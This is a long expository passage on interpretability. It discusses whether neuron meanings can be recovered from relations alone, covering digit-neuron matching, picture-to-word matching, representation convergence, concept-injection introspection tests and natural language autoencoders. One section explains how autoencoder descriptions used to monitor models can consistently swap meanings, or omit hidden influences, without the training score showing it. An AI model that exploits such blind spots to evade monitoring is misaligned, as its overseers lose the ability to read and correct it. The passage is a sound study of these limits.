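Here is an invented example with three digits. In the reference, the similarity is 0.0 for 1 and 3, 0.2 for 1 and 8, and 0.5 for 3 and 8. The shuffled network has neurons A, B and C, with similarities of 0.1 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C. There are six possible orders, and the last column adds up the squared differences over the three pairs:

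| A | B | C | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.21 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.41 |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.41 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.53 |

In the best order, A is the neuron for 1, B is the neuron for 3 and C is the neuron for 8. Ten digits have 3,628,800 possible orders, and Lässig's program tried them all.

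The method identified every output neuron correctly in ten test networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons during training (here 20% of those in the middle layers). It identified 38% in networks with standard training and 12% in untrained networks, compared with 10% for guessing. The two kinds of trained network classified digits about equally well, so good classification doesn't guarantee that neurons can be identified from the weights. Lässig suggests that dropout forces similar digits to share lower neurons, which gives each digit a more distinctive position among the others.

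The method needs more than two neurons, because two neurons have only one similarity between them, and it stays the same when they are swapped. Lässig tested pairs of output neurons and got exactly 50% accuracy, which is chance. Accuracy relative to chance rose with each neuron added. In a separate test, a trained decoder did much worse when it received only one neuron's similarities to the others, without the others' similarities to each other.

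The most important human contribution is the reference table. Someone had to know which neuron stood for which digit in the five reference networks, and those networks had learned the digits from human labels. If that person had swapped "3" and "8" throughout the table, the method would have labeled every 3-neuron "8" and every 8-neuron "3", and the fit would have been just as good. Without names in the table, the method could still show that neuron C in one network has the same role as neuron 7 in another, but not that the role is related to the digit 8.

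Lässig considers the objection that the method is itself an external decoder, like the program that turns a file into a picture. Lässig replies that a file format is an arbitrary convention, whereas this method finds a structure that is already in the networks and carries over to networks with different middle layers. This is a fair answer about the structure, but it doesn't cover the names, which the method copies from the reference.

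Lässig measures ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about the interpretation I given the representation R. For ten equally likely digits, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, before R is known, and falls to zero if R identifies the digit perfectly. As Lässig acknowledges, the experiments actually measure H(I|R, C), where C is the context, including the fact that the network classifies digits. Part of the context can also be recovered, though the test offered only two options, both supplied by people. A trained decoder could tell from the output weights whether a network had learned digits or pictures of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones.

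### Matching pictures to words without any pairs

A reference made of words would not require a network with labelled neurons. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match categories of pictures with their names without using any captioned or labelled pictures. They relied on the idea that "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane" both in a network trained on pictures and in one trained on text.

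They averaged an image network's activations over all the pictures in a category, averaged a language model's activations over several phrases containing the category's name, and calculated the distances between the averages within each network. The best match is the assignment π of names to picture categories that minimises

Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²

Xᵢⱼ is the distance between picture categories i and j, and Y_π(i)π(j) is the distance between the names assigned to them. The sum is small if categories that are close together as pictures get names that are close together as words. The calculation is almost the same as Lässig's, but the reference now comes from text.

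| Pictures | Number of categories | Correct matches | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 80% or 100%, depending on the language model | 10% |
| CINIC-10 (the same ten categories, mostly different pictures) | 10 | up to 100% | 10% |
| Selected categories from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 | more than 10 | high for some sets of fewer than 40, then falling | below 10% |
| CIFAR-10, with clusters in place of categories | 10 | 51.1% | 10% |

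The figures for ten categories and for clusters come from DINOv2, which was trained without labels or captions. The results can vary widely between runs. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, DINOv2 averaged 69.5% with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, although only the random selection of pictures changed.

An assignment also isn't much use unless it is the best one, because an assignment can fit the distances fairly well and still get most of the names wrong. With one pair of models, the best assignment had a mismatch of 0.32 and got every name right, while a random one had a mismatch of about 1.81. A faster algorithm reached an average mismatch of 0.55 but got only 38% of the names right.

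People had already sorted the pictures into ten categories before the matching began, so the method had to name the groups but not find them. They also gave it a list containing only the ten correct names. When Schnaus and colleagues had an algorithm cluster the pictures instead of using the human categories, accuracy fell to 51.1%, still five times chance.

The results for larger sets depend on which categories are included. The researchers picked sets whose distances agreed well across pictures and words, which they calculated using the correct pairing. Someone who didn't know the names could not have made the same selection. The experiment therefore shows that some larger sets can be matched, but a person with 30 unnamed groups of pictures could not tell whether theirs was one of them.

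Some of the agreement may also come from the photographs themselves rather than from what the networks learned. Even when the researchers used an untrained network or the raw pixels, distances between captions agreed better with distances between the correct pictures than with distances between shuffled ones, though the agreement was weaker than with trained networks. The researchers suggest that pictures of similar things tend to have similar colours, as when animals appear in green landscapes. Pictures of cats and dogs, for example, could be close together partly because both show lawns.

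Even so, no one told the method which group contained the cats. The names come from how people use thousands of words in ordinary text, not from anyone's decision about these pictures or this network. The human observer in the critic's argument therefore still contributes, but only by using the language.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

Both experiments work only if different networks arrange things in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes converge, as they improve, on a shared statistical model of reality. They named it after Plato, who held that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. If the hypothesis is right, the relations between "cat" and neighbouring concepts don't depend much on who built the network.

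Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each one, they found the ten nearest pictures according to an image network and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks have more activations and more layers, so the best match between any two layers is more likely to be good by chance. The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions and measuring how much similarity was left. A measure based on all the distances at once had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the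 correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for a measure based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances, and named this weaker claim after Aristotle.

The neighbours may be less alike than they seem. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with far more pictures. The two networks shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 pictures, but only 0.08 with 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be the same in both networks because there is only one other car. In a large one, its nearest neighbour in the image network is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same model of car. The overlap held steady, however, when the number of neighbours grew in proportion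 to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text share broad categories but are organised differently within them.

Other evidence from 2026 points both ways:

- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so much of the similarity between language models may come from their shared design, and training seems to drive them apart.
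- *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) looked at the directions from one example to another instead of the examples' positions. It found that 44 image and language networks largely shared these directions even where the positions differed.

The most recent overview, *From Plato to Aristotle* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), attributes much of the conflict to differences in how strict the tests are. Two networks can agree about neighbours but disagree about distances, and so can pass one test and fail a stricter one. A fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance in a larger collection, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues reported. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for network size can remove too much. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85,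 a drop they could predict from properties of the individual models. They consider it an open question whether networks converge on all distances.

Broad agreement between pictures and text may be enough to identify cats. "Cat", "dog" and "airplane" are coarse categories that pictures and text seem to share, which fits the good results with ten categories. The same method would probably be much worse at identifying which of two groups of cats was the Siamese. Pictures and text may also converge because people produced both, rather than because both reflect a shared reality.

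### Asking a model what someone put into its activations

A language model can generate descriptions of its own activations, so researchers have tested whether these descriptions are accurate. This is hard to test because the model was trained on many human descriptions of inner life and can imitate them regardless of its activations.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and checked whether their answers changed to match. To make a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, a method called concept injection. The model was told that someone might have injected a thought, and was asked whether it noticed one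 and what it was about.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and then named the concept correctly. The order mattered because the pattern might have made the model say "bread", and it could then have inferred the injection from its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they were not just making it more agreeable.

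Other teams tested open models:

| Model | Noticed an injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B without its tendency to refuse | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-27B before it was trained as an assistant | about 40% | no better than chance at noticing | 42.3% |

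The figures for Gemma come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). The last row shows why false alarms matter. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported injections in about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without, so its reports didn't indicate whether an injection had occurred. In another model, whose makers had published copies from each stage of training, the ability to detect injections appeared with training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not with training to imitate good answers.

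The wording of the request also makes a large difference. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model. The model detected 0.3% of the injections, but 39.9% when the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With nine possible concepts, the model's answers carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which one was injected. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

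Noticing an injected concept is more impressive than naming it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that if someone adds a pattern for "bread" near the end of a network, the network unsurprisingly outputs "bread". To notice the injection, the network has to detect that something in its activations doesn't fit the conversation. The paper traced the two abilities to largely separate parts of the network.

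The experiment is seriously limited as a test of whether meaning can be found without a human name, because the researchers knew each pattern's meaning in advance. They made each pattern from a human word and checked whether the model gave the same word. Lindsey also injected random patterns, not made from words. Opus 4.1 noticed them in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were stronger than the word-based patterns. The words it gave for random patterns and for reversed concept patterns followed no apparent rule and included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model was making them up, but nobody could check because there was no human name to compare them with.

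### Training a model to describe activations

Researchers can also train a language model to translate activations into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that are given another model's activations and a question about them. The training questions have known answers, such as which words came just before or after the activation. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) trains a similar model on questions and answers about networks that generate pictures. People or their programs supply the correct answers for both, much as they supply labels for a classifier.

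Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the correct answers. Like the 2012 network, their system is an autoencoder, but its internal code is a piece of English text. One language model turns an activation h into a description z, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

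‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the activation rebuilt from the text. A description is good if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. After training, the systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions have some connection to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description mentioned rabbits. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They then converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. In about half of the attempts, the rhyme changed to match the edit.

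However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the formula doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content, so any code that the second model can reverse would satisfy it. They kept the text in ordinary English by first training both models on summaries written by Claude and penalising the system for drifting too far from that style. Even so, the descriptions often contain false claims about the conversation, and these don't become rarer with training, though the broad theme is more reliable than the details.

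Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the training score can't detect a wrong choice of words. Let AV be the model that writes the description, and let σ be any consistent replacement of texts by other texts. Suppose AV applies the replacement to everything it writes, and AR reverses it before reading. Then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

Suppose a system writes its own labels for a network's activations, then rebuilds the activations from those labels. If it swapped "cat" and "dog" both when writing the labels and when reading them, the swaps would cancel out. The system would rebuild exactly the same activations, and its score would not change.

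An experiment that Denamganaï cites comes close to showing this in practice. Zhang and Turner started such a system on implausible descriptions. After training, it accounted for 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the normal version, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6%. Apparently the starting text determined what the words meant, and training put little pressure on those meanings to change.

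Denamganaï also measured how much the descriptions help a reader. For each of 96 conversations with a Qwen model and 93 with a Gemma model, another language model acted as the reader and had to pick out one true statement from eight false ones that differed from it in one or two details. The results were scaled so that 0% is the reader's score with an unrelated description and 100% is perfect. With the right description, the reader scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. Readers were much better at telling which conversation a description belonged to, so the descriptions convey the topic but lose most of the detail.

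The descriptions also leave out facts that a reader could not look up in the conversation. In another test, a simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Can relations alone fix a meaning?

Lässig's experiment and the blind matching suggest that an activation's meaning may be its position among other activations. An activation would mean "cat" if it were close to the one for "dog", fairly close to the one for "rabbit" and far from the one for "airplane", regardless of anything outside the system. Lässig draws on philosophers who apply this idea to consciousness and define the experience of red by its place among the experiences of other colours.

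The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection to theories of this kind in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or the relations are like. Newman replied that we would then learn almost nothing, because any large enough collection of things has any structure you like.

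The three neurons from the earlier example, whose similarities were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, show why. Someone could assign the same numbers to pairs of unrelated objects: 0.1 to a spoon and a lamp, 0.3 to the spoon and a hat, and 0.6 to the lamp and the hat. In mathematics, that list counts as a relation, and it gives the objects the same structure as the neurons for 1, 3 and 8. If having the same structure were enough for meaning, the neurons would stand for the spoon, the lamp and the hat just as well as for the digits. Russell accepted the objection.

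The usual reply is that only genuine relations count, such as how alike two things look, and not invented lists. This answers the trivial version of the objection to the experiments. Lässig and Schnaus and colleagues fixed their measures of similarity before they looked for a match, so the match could have failed, as it did for the untrained networks. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that structure alone fixes meaning, because "looks alike" is not a pattern of numbers and something other than the pattern has to pick it out.

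Genuine relations between categories can also fail to identify every category. If we know only that "cat" and "dog" are closer to each other than to "airplane", we can identify the airplane but not which of the other two is the cat. Telling them apart takes another difference, such as dogs being a little closer to wolves. If cats and dogs had exactly the same distances to everything else, matching could not separate them. More categories usually provide more such differences, which is why Lässig's method improves with the number of neurons.

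Lässig's method also returns a best match when the right answer isn't among the options. Given a network that classifies clothing, it would still choose the best of 3,628,800 ways to match the clothing categories to digits. The poor fit might reveal the mistake, but only to someone who knew how good a fit to expect. Räz's point about choosing the best explanation from a bad list applies here too.

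The experiments show that swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" on a classifier's display often conflicts with something inside the network, contrary to the critic's claim. If the network has enough categories, the relations among its neurons can fit the original labels better than the swapped ones, and a program can detect the swap without seeing any pictures. The program can't detect the swap if it has only the output weights of a two-category classifier.

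The critic can make the swap more thorough, though, by also exchanging "cat" and "dog" in the reference networks, or in all the text that a language model learns from, along with "purr" and "bark", "kitten" and "puppy", and so on. The relations among the words then stay the same, so the program detects no error. When the words are matched to pictures, "dog" now goes with the cats, which is no longer a mistake because "dog" is the word for cats in the altered language. The neuron still responds to the same pictures, and the relations among the words don't determine which pictures those are.

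A neuron's relations to other neurons can be excellent evidence of what it stands for without being the reason it stands for it, just as a fingerprint can identify a person without making them who they are. A network trained on rainfall is very unlikely to have the same relations among its neurons as one trained on animals, so finding those relations is good evidence that the neurons stand for animals. But if a rainfall network did have them, its neurons would still respond to rain.

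The evidence so far also concerns easier cases than the 2012 cat neuron. Lässig's neurons belonged to classifiers that people had trained with labels, and Schnaus and colleagues matched averages of whole patterns of activation instead of single neurons. To name the cat neuron this way, someone would have to find a match for it among neurons that no one had assigned to any category, and many of those neurons may not correspond to any word.
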